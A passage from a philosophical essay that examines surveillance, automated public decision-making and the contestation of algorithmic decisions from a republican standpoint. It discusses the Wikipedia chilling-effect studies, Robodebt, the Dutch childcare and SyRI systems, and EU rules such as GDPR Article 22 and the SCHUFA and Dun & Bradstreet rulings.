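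A bare possibility of misuse is not enough for domination. Danaher remarks that if someone shipped all the data to a distant galaxy, where nobody could ever use them to govern, there would be almost nothing left to debate. A republican therefore has to show that somebody can use the records against the people they describe, and that those people have no effective check on that use.

Hoye and Monaghan make the stronger claim that indiscriminate state surveillance is "ipso facto dominating" because it requires "universal ingratiation" from citizens. This ties domination too closely to how people respond. Citizens who have never heard of a surveillance programme don't ingratiate themselves in response to it, but it may still put them in somebody's power. Researchers have tried to establish empirically whether people who do know about such programmes adapt to them.

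### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, asked whether Wikipedia readers then avoided topics that might look suspicious. He took 48 English articles that matched terrorism keywords on a list from the Department of Homeland Security, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban", and added up their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. He then fitted one straight line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after:

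$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 P_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is total views in month $t$, $D_t$ is 0 before the disclosures and 1 after them, $P_t$ is the number of months since the disclosures, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of $Y_t$ that the lines don't explain. If surveillance deters people from lawful reading, which lawyers call a chilling effect, $\beta_2$ should be negative. If the deterrence grows, $\beta_3$ should be negative too.

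Penney ran the analysis with and without the article on Hamas, because fighting in Gaza had raised its views from about 72,000 in a normal month to 1.2 million in July 2014. Views of the other 47 articles had been growing by 41,421 a month. They dropped immediately by 693,617, or 24%. The monthly trend also changed by −67,513 ($\beta_3$), so views then fell by 26,092 a month.

| English Wikipedia articles | Immediate drop, June 2013 | Trend afterwards |
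|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism | 24% | Growth turned into decline |
| The 30 most privacy-sensitive of these | 26% | Growth turned into decline |
| 23 on domestic security | 19%, not significant | No significant change |
| 34 on infrastructure | 2%, not significant | No significant change |
| All articles | 15% | No significant change |

Since Wikipedia as a whole lost 15% of its traffic that month, Penney treats only about 10 percentage points of the drop as a possible effect of surveillance. The subtraction is rough, because the infrastructure articles hardly lost any readers. The comparison with the domestic security articles is also weaker than it looks, since 19% is close to 26%, although only the larger drop is statistically significant. The comparison becomes more convincing when Penney corrects for the similarity between neighbouring months, which changes the figures to 7% and 25%.

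Penney's result agrees with an earlier study by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, who found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by 5% after the disclosures. *Recent research* (2017), a review in the Wikipedia editors' newspaper *The Signpost*, praised Penney's "methodological diligence".

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used Penney as an expert witness in a lawsuit against the NSA, and the US Department of Justice hired a statistician to respond. Salzberg (2019), in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, pointed out that views of 35 of the 48 articles in the study peaked before May 2013. Total views, excluding the Hamas article, peaked in April, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing. A model that allows for only one break in the trend, in June, may make an earlier decline look like an effect of the disclosures. Salzberg also added figures up to November 2018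 and found no long-term fall below the earlier level.

One of his objections seems mistaken. He complained that only half of the monthly totals lie inside the model's 95% confidence band, but such a band usually expresses uncertainty about the average trend, so it needn't contain 95% of the monthly totals.

Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, defended adding up views across articles, because views of any single article rise and fall with the news. He noted that the four articles Salzberg had singled out, on Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan, were among those that survey respondents had rated least sensitive. Views of the 23 most sensitive articles rose until June 2013, dropped, and then kept falling until his data ended in 2014. To address the Boston explanation, he compared models that placed the break in March, April, May or June.

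A temporary chill remains plausible, particularly for articles about bombs, but monthly totals can't easily separate it from fading interest in the Boston attack. Penney's suggestion that the chill might be permanent looks weak given the later figures. The evidence is also far from showing universal ingratiation, since about three-quarters of the reading continued even in the month of the drop. When Penney asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid these topics if they knew the government was monitoring, the average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), slightly below the midpoint.

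### When applicants think an AI is assessing them

The clearest evidence that people conform to a rule they have guessed comes from *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025), which reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In one experiment, 1,789 people applying for a place in a pool of research participants ranked eight qualities, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The researchers told some applicants that an algorithm would assess their ranking and told the others that a person would. The ranks of the four analytical qualities add up to between 10, if an applicant put all four first, and 26, if all four came last. The median total was 16 for applicants who expected an algorithm and 18 for those who expected a person.

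People adapt to human assessors as well. In one experiment, 1,138 people rated on a seven-point scale how analytically they approached tasks. The average was 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected an AI. If an employer took only people who scored above 6, 27% of the participants would qualify under AI assessment but not under human assessment. That figure depends on the researchers' choice of cut-off, and some of those people might have scored above it on a second attempt anyway.

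Goergen and colleagues attribute the shift to a popular belief that AI gives more weight to analysis than to feeling. To test this, they asked some participants to write down a reason an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuitions. These participants then ranked the analytical qualities lower than people who expected a human assessor did.

An applicant who guesses wrongly about an AI may hide the qualities the employer is looking for. Employers can also cause this problem by telling applicants too little. Some laws now require them to disclose AI assessment, but an applicant who learns only that an AI will assess her has to guess what it assesses. Telling applicants that a human would make the final decision reduced the effect but did not remove it.

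The evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. Equalture, a recruitment software company, let the researchers survey 1,421 people who had applied for jobs through its games. The more strongly applicants suspected that an algorithm was assessing them, the more they said they had adjusted their behaviour, but the correlation was only 0.12, which accounts for between 1% and 2% of the variation. The researchers also advertised the same event-planning job twice on Upwork, a site for freelancers. The 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (intuitive) to 7 (analytical), averaging 4.41 when the advertisement mentioned an AI assessor and 4.02 when it mentioned a human. However, the researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment, and their question told applicants to "convince" the AI or the recruiter, which drew attention to who was assessing them.

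Republican theorists would expect people to adapt more to assessors they depend on more. In a sample representative of the US population, the effect seemed stronger among unemployed people than among those with jobs, but the evidence was too weak to rely on. Applicants are also assessed once, whereas an employee whose messages feed into a score is assessed every day. She might work out what counts, or stop thinking about it, so these results may not carry over to continuous monitoring.

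### Fear without domination, domination without fear

Changes in behaviour are a poor measure of domination, because Pettit's eyeball test depends on whether people have reason to be afraid, not on whether they feel afraid. De Zwart argues in *Freedom From Domination and Our Technological Predicament* that Pettit's point that people can be dominated without knowing it also applies to companies like Google and Facebook. Deference also doesn't always come from fear of interference, and Pettit mentions people who defer because they want someone's affection or patronage.

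The NSA already had its surveillance powers in May 2013, but readers learned much more about them in June. If those powers made readers unfree, they did so before anyone stopped reading. Penney's study can't detect that loss of freedom because it looks for a change in June, which measures the effect of publicity. In the AI assessment experiments, by contrast, people changed how they presented themselves even though the researchers could do little more than keep them out of a research pool, which doesn't threaten a basic liberty.

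So republicans also shouldn't take much comfort if the readers came back. Penney cites scholars who expect online chilling effects to be temporary because people quickly get used to new norms. But people can get used to a power that is still as uncontrolled as before. Widespread silence among well-informed people is still a good reason to find out who controls the records.

### Costs that non-interference can count

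Defenders of non-interference may reply that their theory already recognises the loss suffered by people who hold back for fear of a likely penalty. They are largely right. Even Pettit counts making a penalty more likely as interference, so an employer that makes staff more likely to lose a pay rise if they discuss a union has already interfered with them. Berlin's followers can agree. Carter would add that the staff are less able to discuss the union and still get the rise. Defenders of non-interference could go further and say that a reader who wants to look up car bombs in private loses that option once an agency records what she reads. Hoye and Monaghan therefore underestimate what the rival theory can explain.

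The theories differ when the risk of punishment is low, as it probably was for Wikipedia readers. Penney knew of no evidence that anyone had been prosecuted or punished for reading the site. If a penalty was very unlikely, defenders of non-interference can say that the readers lost little freedom and suffered mainly from an exaggerated fear. A republican would ask why it was unlikely. If courts would have thrown out any prosecution for reading an encyclopedia, the readers were protected, and their fear of prosecution was unfounded on both theories.

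But people may fear that officials will label them deviant or that their records will leak, rather than that they will be prosecuted. The legal scholar Daniel Solove emphasises these risks, and Penney finds his account more plausible here. Courts are less help against a secret label, because the person may never learn that she has one. If officials can attach such labels as they please and use them to limit where she travels or works, she depends on their restraint, even if they rarely do so. The republican theory adds this dependence to the complaint about likely penalties.

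### Openness, antipower and privacy

The employer might calm its staff by promising not to penalise anyone's messages or by publishing its scoring rule, but it could still change its mind, like the credit bureau's owner. For this reason, Hall, in *A Republican Critique of Transparency*, objects to the idea that people should trust whoever watches them as long as the watching is open. The people being watched also need a chance to help decide the rules.

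Hoye and Monaghan doubt that the usual republican institutions can provide this. Republicans favour setting institutions against one another so that each limits the rest. In Danaher's account of their argument, surveillance crosses the boundaries between institutions. If the police can buy location records from an app company, a strict limit on what the police collect themselves does little to restrain them. Hoye and Monaghan conclude that when anyone can watch cheaply, competition between institutions increases domination. They also call surveillance "functionally agentless", because so many bodies collect and share data in secret that no single one matters much. Danaher isn't convinced that republicans need to accept domination without agents, since organisations can be agents too. In the employer's case there is plainly someone to hold responsible.

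Danaher notes that some activists instead want citizens to use cheap surveillance tools to monitor those who govern them. That could expose abuses but leave the imbalance of power in place. For example, if staff could read their managers' messages, the managers would still decide their pay.

Hoye and Monaghan propose a dedicated "antipower" against surveillance, together with stronger privacy. At the employer, the antipower might be a staff committee that can inspect the software and veto changes to what it scores. Stronger privacy might mean a rule that the software can't read private messages between colleagues. The committee could become lax or fall under the managers' influence, but neither the present managers nor any later owner of the business could read messages that the employer never collected.

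## Automated decisions by public authorities

An employee who objects to being scored can at least look for another job, but someone who lives on benefits can't take her claim to another government. Republicans call domination by the state *imperium*. They accept that officials must be able to tax, fine and refuse people, provided that the public controls how they do it. Software now makes or prepares many of these decisions. Some philosophers fear that the public will lose control of them as a result, while others hope that officials will have less power to decide as they please.

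### Danaher's argument

The fear has its best-known statement in the work of Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*. He borrows the form of his argument from David Estlund, who asked why the people who know best shouldn't simply rule. Estlund's answer was that the reasons behind a decision must be open to the people it binds, and expertise doesn't guarantee that. Danaher thinks the same is true of software. With its supporting steps filled in, his argument runs like this:

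1. Public authorities coerce people, so their decision procedures must be legitimate.
2. A procedure is legitimate only if the people subject to it can understand it and take part in it.
3. To understand it, they must be able to examine the factors that produce the decisions, and not just know the general aim.
4. Governments turn to algorithmic systems because these seem faster or more accurate than officials.
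5. The more governments rely on such systems, the harder it becomes for people to examine the factors or take part.
6. So reliance on algorithmic systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

The argument relies heavily on step 3. A taxpayer who knows only that a program picks out likely evaders can't argue that it is wrong about her. Danaher doesn't require her to follow every calculation, but he never says exactly how much detail is enough.

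He gives three reasons for step 5. Laws protecting trade secrets or government investigations keep many systems confidential. Learned models produce rules that even their programmers may not be able to explain. New programs are built on top of old ones, so nobody understands the whole system.

Danaher counts both secrecy and complexity as sources of opacity, but they need different remedies. He reserves the word "hiddenness" for the covert collection of data, which he treats as a matter of privacy. A legislature can end secrecy by requiring publication, but that wouldn't make a large learned model easier to follow. If a government hid a formula that anyone could follow, step 5 would be true for reasons unrelated to technology.

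Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects that opacity makes a government illegitimate only through the breaches of rights and duties that follow from it. Volkov also doubts that algorithmic decision-makers have such duties in the relevant sense. The first point seems right. The second matters less as long as officials choose the software, because they still owe people reasons, even if they buy a program that can't provide them.

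### Resisting algocracy or living with it

Danaher mostly thinks governments should not stop using such systems, because data-gathering technology is everywhere and the benefits are considerable. Understaffed tax offices, for example, can use them to find evasion that no official would spot. He also takes seriously Tal Zarsky's suggestion that automation could protect minorities from biased officials, though he notes that programmers can build the same biases into the software.

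These are good reasons against dismantling everything, but it is possible to resist some uses and accept others. A legislature could let a machine-learning model choose which tax returns to audit but forbid it to cut anyone's benefits. The spread of smartphones also doesn't make it hard for an agency to switch off one program.

The alternative is to keep the systems and find some way for people to stay involved. Danaher discusses four proposals:

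- Human review fails if the reviewer can't understand the system. If experts can understand it, he fears that citizens and courts will have to defer to them, which brings back Estlund's problem.
- Drugs or implants that improve people's reasoning might narrow the gap between citizens and experts, but probably not the gap between people and software.
- Citizens could watch officials in return, but recording an official doesn't explain a calculation that no official made.
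- People could use algorithms of their own to interpret the government's. They would then depend on whoever built those algorithms, and might just defer to a different machine.

He concludes, rather pessimistically, that some combination of review and enhancement is the most viable answer. His objection to review seems too strong. Courts already hear testimony from accountants and pathologists, and on the republican view an expert is dangerous only if nobody can check her work or call another expert. The last proposal also looks more practical than it did in 2016, since anyone can now ask a chatbot to explain an official letter, though a chatbot can't explain a rule that the agency hasn't disclosed.

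### The case for removing officials' discretion

Sparks and Jayaram start from the other danger. Laws can't apply themselves, so officials have to interpret them, and people then depend on officials' judgement. Pettit thinks such discretion is acceptable on four conditions:

1. People can contest the decision, and abuse is punishable.
2. The decision-maker is someone people trust, by local standards of when trust is well placed.
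3. Citizens have equal influence over the laws that constrain her.
4. Those laws rest on reasons that everyone can accept as relevant.

Sparks and Jayaram doubt that this is enough. Suppose all four conditions hold for a law that lets police search anyone on "reasonable suspicion". The phrase is vague, so courts will often defer to the officer, and a pedestrian the officer stops is still subject to his will. Trust in the police is also hard to secure. Pettit could reply that some discretion is unavoidable, but they think this reply fails once decisions can be automated.

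They give three reasons why automation should reduce domination. First, a program has no will that people could be subject to. Second, it applies the same rule every time, so people can know in advance how it will treat them. Third, people don't have to be polite to it, because it has no moods. They add that software may misread a law, but never in bad faith.

Sparks and Jayaram consider the objection that software is only a tool of the people in power. They answer that the same is true of laws, and cite Lovett's view that even self-serving rules reduce domination. They accept that many republicans will want more than this, and propose holding automated systems to the standard that stops laws from merely carrying out the will of lawmakers. Elected representatives, or people they authorise, would introduce the system, citizens could contest its decisions, and it would use only factors that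 everyone can accept.

This is a reasonable answer, but it relies mainly on democratic control rather than on automation. They also suggest that a second automated system might hear appeals, since a human judge would bring discretion back. If the second system contained the same mistaken rule as the first, it would confirm the errors that rule had caused.

Sparks and Jayaram end with doubts about what they call role-reversibility. Officials are sometimes subject to the laws they apply, and a juror could have been the defendant, but neither is true of a program. They don't put much weight on this difference, because most judges will never be defendants either. They care more that people can judge officials in return. A claimant can blame or resent a harsh official, who may feel it and relent. She can criticise a program, but resenting it is pointless, and its designers may say that they couldn't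 foresee her case. Sparks and Jayaram aren't sure how much a democratic community loses as a result.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a useful test of both arguments, because it replaced officials' checks with a very simple rule. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held a figure for the year. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) describes how a program compared the two and sent out debt notices. Where it had no better information, it divided the year's income evenly:

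$$\text{assumed fortnightly income} = \frac{\text{annual income}}{26}$$

Suppose a student earns A\$1,300 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefits. For the other 13 fortnights she has no work and receives a benefit that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A\$100. (These figures are invented.) The government has paid her correctly. The program spreads her A\$16,900 over 26 fortnights and treats her as having earned A\$650 in each. It therefore calculates that she was overpaid by A\$275 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and bills her A\$3,575.

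Students were especially exposed because the Australian tax year and academic year don't coincide, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out. Officials had used averaging before, but seldom and usually with the recipient's agreement, according to the lawyers' magazine LSJ. Under Robodebt, people in effect had to disprove the debt. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so they might need payslips more than five years old.

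Counts of the people affected differ. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A\$750 million from 381,000 people. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* says the scheme affected more than 440,000, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Some of these figures may count people who paid, and others may count everyone who received a demand. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A\$475 million, subject to court approval, which would bring total redress to about A\$2.4 billion, including cancelled debts.

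Recipients could challenge their debts before a tribunal, and many won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous rulings rejected averaging, yet the scheme continued until 2019. Each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. The department could therefore lose a case, cancel the debt and keep sending the same demand to other people. In 2019, a Federal Court case finally established that debts calculated this way were invalid.

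In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme's use of averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). According to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*, one of the two was a senior manager who intentionally misled another department's officials while preparing a Cabinet submission in 2015.

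None of this involved machine learning. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who says that Robodebt wasn't technically an AI system. Anyone who saw the formula could follow it, but the government didn't clearly tell people that it had used the formula on them, and they had no way to make the government stop. So Danaher is right that the public needs to understand and take part in such decisions, but the complexity that worries him most didn't cause the problem here.

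Sparks and Jayaram's three reasons all applied to Robodebt. The program had no will, treated everyone by the same rule and was unaffected by deference. That wasn't enough by their own answer to the objection about tools of power, because the scheme failed their conditions. It also broke the law it was supposed to apply, so it can't have been a more complete form of the rule of law. Lazar (2024) argues in *Automatic Authorities* that people subject to a program that merely applies fixed rules may in fact be subject to whoever put it in place. Recipients no longer depended on a local clerk's discretion, but they still depended on senior officials who ignored warnings that the scheme was unlawful. People who wanted someone held responsible had to wait for the corruption findings, which came eleven years after the Cabinet submission.

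### Two Dutch systems

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a learned model, harsh officials and a harsh rule. Parents received the benefit in advance and had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. Until 2019 the tax authority treated entitlement as all or nothing. A parent who received €10,000 and couldn't prove she had paid the last €200 of her own share might have to repay all €10,000.

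From 2013 the model scored applications for their risk of being wrong or fraudulent, and staff examined those with the highest scores. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that staff were not told why an application had scored highly. Human review was therefore weak in the way Danaher predicts. An official who knows only that a family's application scored highly may well search it for faults such as a missing receipt.

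But officials did much of the damage without using the model. In one investigation, they stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used the same childminding agency. Removing this discretion might have helped, as Sparks and Jayaram would expect, but not if the software still used nationality and enforced the same repayment rule.

Officials initially estimated that about 26,000 parents had been wronged, and by 2025 the compensation authority had recognised more than 40,000. Parents could appeal, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law, so even a careful appeal was likely to fail. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The parliamentary inquiry report *Unprecedented Injustice* concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated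 basic principles of the rule of law, and also criticised parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month.

System Risk Indication (SyRI) was a Dutch system that combined records on matters such as work, tax, housing and benefits to flag people whom officials might investigate for fraud. The main issue was secrecy. The government refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people could change their behaviour to avoid being flagged. It also did not automatically tell people that SyRI had flagged them, so they had little chance to object. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued instead.

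In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law authorising SyRI violated the right to private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the system too hard to verify and the safeguards inadequate. The ruling supports Danaher's demand that people be able to examine the factors behind a decision. It doesn't show that learned models can never meet that demand, because the court couldn't establish how complex the model was, and if it was simple, publishing it might have solved the problem.

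### Searching visa holders' posts

A newer American programme, "Catch and Revoke", combines automated searching with very broad human discretion. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students, and would revoke the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. The programme affects speech, a standard basic liberty.

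The department has published little about the software, which may matter less than its reputation suggests. At a trial that summer, an immigration official said that human analysts had worked through a list of about 5,000 names, most of them from a private website that profiles critics of Israel. In September 2025, federal judge William Young ruled that the government's wider policy of targeting non-citizens for pro-Palestinian speech violated the First Amendment. Individual students have fewer options, because American law allows almost no judicial review of visa revocations outside deportation proceedings.

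Sparks and Jayaram's argument gives little reassurance here, because the software finds people on whom officials can use a power they already had, rather than applying a settled rule in an official's place. When staff had to read every post themselves, their limited time protected most students. That was never a proper check, but automated searching removes that protection and leaves the officials' discretion intact.

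### When one error reaches everyone

Suppose 1,000 clerks handle 400 benefit claims each, and every clerk has a 1% chance of misreading a new rule and getting all 400 claims wrong. On average, ten clerks will misread it, producing 4,000 wrong decisions. A single program that decides all 400,000 claims, with the same 1% chance of getting them all wrong, also produces 4,000 wrong decisions on average, but the actual number will be either zero or 400,000.

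The clerks' errors are also easier to notice, because two neighbours with the same earnings may receive different answers, and one of them complains. When a program gives everybody the same wrong answer, comparing letters doesn't reveal the error. But one correction to the program can fix every case, as long as somebody can force the agency to make it.

| System | Could people follow the rule if they saw it? | Did the authority disclose it? | Who kept discretion? |
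|---|---|---|---|
| Red-light camera | Yes | Yes | Whoever sets the fine and times the lights |
| Robodebt | Yes | Not clearly | Senior officials and ministers |
| Dutch childcare risk model | Probably not in detail | No | Senior officials and the staff who examined families |
| SyRI | Unknown | No | The agencies that chose whom to investigate |
| American visa reviews | Unknown | No | The State Department |

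Automation like the traffic camera, which Sparks and Jayaram mention as an existing example, reduces domination because it takes discretion from the officer without giving more of it to anyone else. Unlike a camera, a traffic officer can let off a friend or stop a driver whose face he dislikes. Drivers know the rule the camera enforces and can check the photograph, and a court can cancel the fine.

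For more complicated decisions, somebody outside the agency also has to check that the program applies the law as it stands. Such a check might have stopped Robodebt within a week. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies tell people when they use automated decisions, give them a clear way to seek review, and let independent experts examine their rules and algorithms. It is just as important that the agency has to prove a debt before collecting it, and has to re-examine every case decided in the same way after a successful challenge. Otherwise people who can't find their payslips or don't appeal keep paying for a mistake the agency already knows about.

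Drivers need these protections even with the red-light camera. If a city shortens the amber light, the camera will consistently fine thousands of careful drivers, and its photographs of cars crossing on red will seem to justify the fines. A driver would need the timing records to show what had happened, and a ruling that cancelled only her own fine would not correct the light's timing.

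## Contesting algorithmic decisions

If a traffic camera fines a driver at a badly timed light, the driver can vote against the mayor, but fined drivers may be a small minority, and other voters may like the revenue. Having a vote therefore doesn't guarantee control. Pettit's answer is contestatory democracy, in which people can challenge particular decisions as well as choose who makes them. Lawmakers often offer a similar remedy to people affected by automated decisions. How much it protects them depends on who hears the challenge and what that person can change.

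### Authors and editors

*Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (Pettit, 2002) starts from the claim that few people would call a country democratic, however fair its elections, if it had no viable opposition or independent judges. In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), Pettit argues that democracy should make government follow public reasons, the considerations that everyone in a society accepts as relevant to policy, and that elections alone do not ensure this. "That would make life hard for those of us in the countryside" is such a reason, but "that would give my group an advantage over yours" is not.

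A government can go wrong by overlooking a policy that public reasons support, or by adopting one that serves only a faction. Elections help with the first problem, because candidates compete to find policies that voters will like, but they do less about the second. A majority can vote for its own interests, and insiders with money or office can advance theirs without voters noticing. In an essay for the IEET, Danaher mentions religious or ethnic minorities that the majority consistently outvotes. Their members may vote all their lives without affecting policy.

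Pettit therefore wants citizens to edit laws as well as write them through their representatives. He describes three kinds of editorial control. A newspaper's editors can reject or amend an article. Writers also hold back what they expect the editors to reject. Even when the editors print an article unchanged, they share responsibility for it because they could have stopped it. Pettit calls this last kind virtual control.

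Virtual control over software is hard to achieve. An editor who lets an article through has normally read it, but a borrower who doesn't challenge her credit score may not know she has one, so a lender can't fairly take her silence as approval.

In his 1997 book, Pettit says that people can challenge a decision effectively only if they have a basis for arguing, a channel for speaking and a forum that will hear them properly. They needn't win, but the 2004 paper adds that they must have "some prospect of success" and that whoever hears them must be separate from whoever made the decision.

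Giving this job to courts and tribunals risks sidelining the people in favour of an elite. In lecture notes, Pettit (2024) complains that liberal checks on majorities seem to do this. In the 2004 paper he nevertheless wants courts to be free of politicians' control. He thinks they can serve democracy because their job is to test laws against public reasons, which citizens themselves accept. Dzoba thinks Pettit's institutions leave ordinary citizens badly equipped to check officials, and wants citizens to have more direct ways to do so.

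Pettit is writing about governments. A bank's loan applicants have no vote in the bank, so they have no say in its rules, even indirectly, except where the law sets them. Their power to challenge its decisions matters more as a result, because they have little other power over the bank.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank refuses anyone who scores below 600 on the credit bureau's formula, $600 + 10y - 40m - 15q$. An applicant has lived at her address for five years and has applied for credit once in the last six months. She has never missed a payment, but the bureau has recorded one that belongs to another woman with the same name. Her score is $600 + 50 - 40 - 15 = 595$, and the bank turns her down. To put this right, she needs six things:

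1. Notice. She must learn that a score decided the matter and who produced it. Otherwise she may blame her salary and apply elsewhere, which costs her another 15 points.
2. Usable reasons. "Your score was too low" gives her nothing to dispute. She has to see the missed payment on her record and learn that it made the difference.
3. Standing. Somebody must have a duty to hear her. The bank may tell her that the score is the bureau's business, and the bureau may reply that the bank made the decision.
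4. An independent reviewer. A clerk at the bureau who looks up the same record will find the same missed payment, and he has no reason to embarrass his employer.
5. A remedy. The reviewer must be able to have the record corrected and the application reconsidered, and soon enough for the loan still to be of use.
6. Power to change the system. The bureau matches debts to people by name alone. If her victory corrects only her own record, everyone else with a common name is still exposed to the same mistake.

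If any of the first five is missing, the refusal can stand however good her evidence is, so she depends on the goodwill of the bank or the bureau. If only the sixth is missing, she has a check on one decision, but the bureau's owner still has uncontrolled power over the rule that produced it.

### Reasons that help someone win

Researchers have developed many ways of explaining a model's output, but most are better suited to helping an applicant meet the model's criteria than to helping her contest its decision. A counterfactual explanation tells her what change would have produced a different result, for example that she would have scored 610 with no recent applications. If she waits until her recent application drops off her record, she will get the loan, but the false missed payment will remain. Computer scientists call this recourse. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability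 (2026)* points out that contestation is instead backward-looking, because it aims to change a decision that someone has already made.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that common explanation methods can't justify overturning a decision, even when they expose something odd. For example, an explanation might show that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. That suggests the model is wrong about somebody like her, but its decision about her may still be right. They recommend three other kinds of evidence.

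One ground for contesting a decision is a mistake in the data. The applicant should be able to run the model again with corrected figures to prove that the mistake mattered. For example, she might change her missed payments from one to zero and find that her score rises to 635. *Beyond Explanation (2026)* proposes a legal right to run such tests, which wouldn't require the company to reveal how its model works. The company could still limit the number of tests so that nobody could reconstruct the model from its outputs.

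Another is disagreement between equally good models. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as its random starting weights. Suppose a bank trains 100 versions that are equally accurate overall, and 60 of them would refuse an applicant while 40 would accept her. Whatever the right answer is, at least 40 versions have it wrong. If $p$ is the share that would accept her, then

$$P(\text{a randomly chosen version is wrong about her}) \ge \min(p,\,1-p).$$

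The bank can no longer claim that its data were enough to decide her case, though the 60 versions that refused her may be right. The test will miss any error that all 100 versions learned from the same records, because they will agree.

Finally, an applicant may have evidence that the model didn't use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. The applicant then has to persuade a person that the new fact matters, because the model has no input for it.

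All three hold the bank to its own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside challenges to those standards, such as the objection that the bank demands too much certainty before it lends. They also assume that a bank wants to lend to people who will repay and will therefore listen. Republicans can't rely on the bank's willingness to listen, and Pettit's editors may reject a policy outright as well as correct its mistakes.

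### Building contestation in, or legislating for it

In their 2023 framework, "contestable AI by design", Kars Alfrink and colleagues make the ability to intervene part of a system from the start. They recommend explanations, human review on request, built-in safeguards, controls that let people influence a decision while the system is making it, and tools that let outsiders examine the system. They also want developers to involve people who disagree about what the system should do. Their aim, as quoted in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, is a "procedural relationship between decision-subjects and human controllers".

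In 2021, the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban proposed an individual right to contest AI decisions, modeled on due process. They distinguish such rights by whether the law sets precise rules or a general standard, and by whether it mostly prescribes a procedure or also gives people substantive grounds on which to win. A rule that a credit bureau must answer within 30 days is easy to enforce, but the bureau could comply by refusing the request within that time. A substantive ground, such as a requirement that the bureau delete any debt it can't prove, helps the applicant more.

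The two proposals complement each other. The owner can remove an appeal button that the law doesn't require, and a legal right is of little use if nobody can trace which record lowered the score. If a legislature could adopt only one, the legal right would limit the owner's power more, because a court could order him to build the missing design features.

### What European law gives the applicant

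The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains an explicit right to contest some automated decisions. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract or the person explicitly consents, but it must then offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to express their view, and a way to contest the decision. National or EU law may also authorise such decisions if it provides suitable safeguards. Kaminski and Urban call the right to contest "barely articulated", as Freiesleben and colleagues note. Article 22 doesn't specify who must hear a challenge, by when, or what would make it succeed.

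The word "solely" also excludes many decisions, which is one reason for the scholarly doubts that *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making (2025)* reports. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, which concerned a German credit agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. When a bank relies heavily on the score, the applicant therefore has standing against the agency, which can no longer argue that it only calculated a number and that the bank made the decision.

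In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU considered what explanation a company owes a person about an automated decision. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. It did so even though her score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) states that an explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, and cannot just hand over a complicated formula. Telling her how different data would have changed the result may be sufficient.

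MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that if the company claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. This is a sensible compromise, since someone independent sees the evidence even when the applicant doesn't, but it helps her only if she is willing to pursue the matter that far.

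Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions in which a human took part. Anyone seriously affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, according to the amended text published by Osborne Clarke (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk. But Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and it gives no right to have the decision changed.

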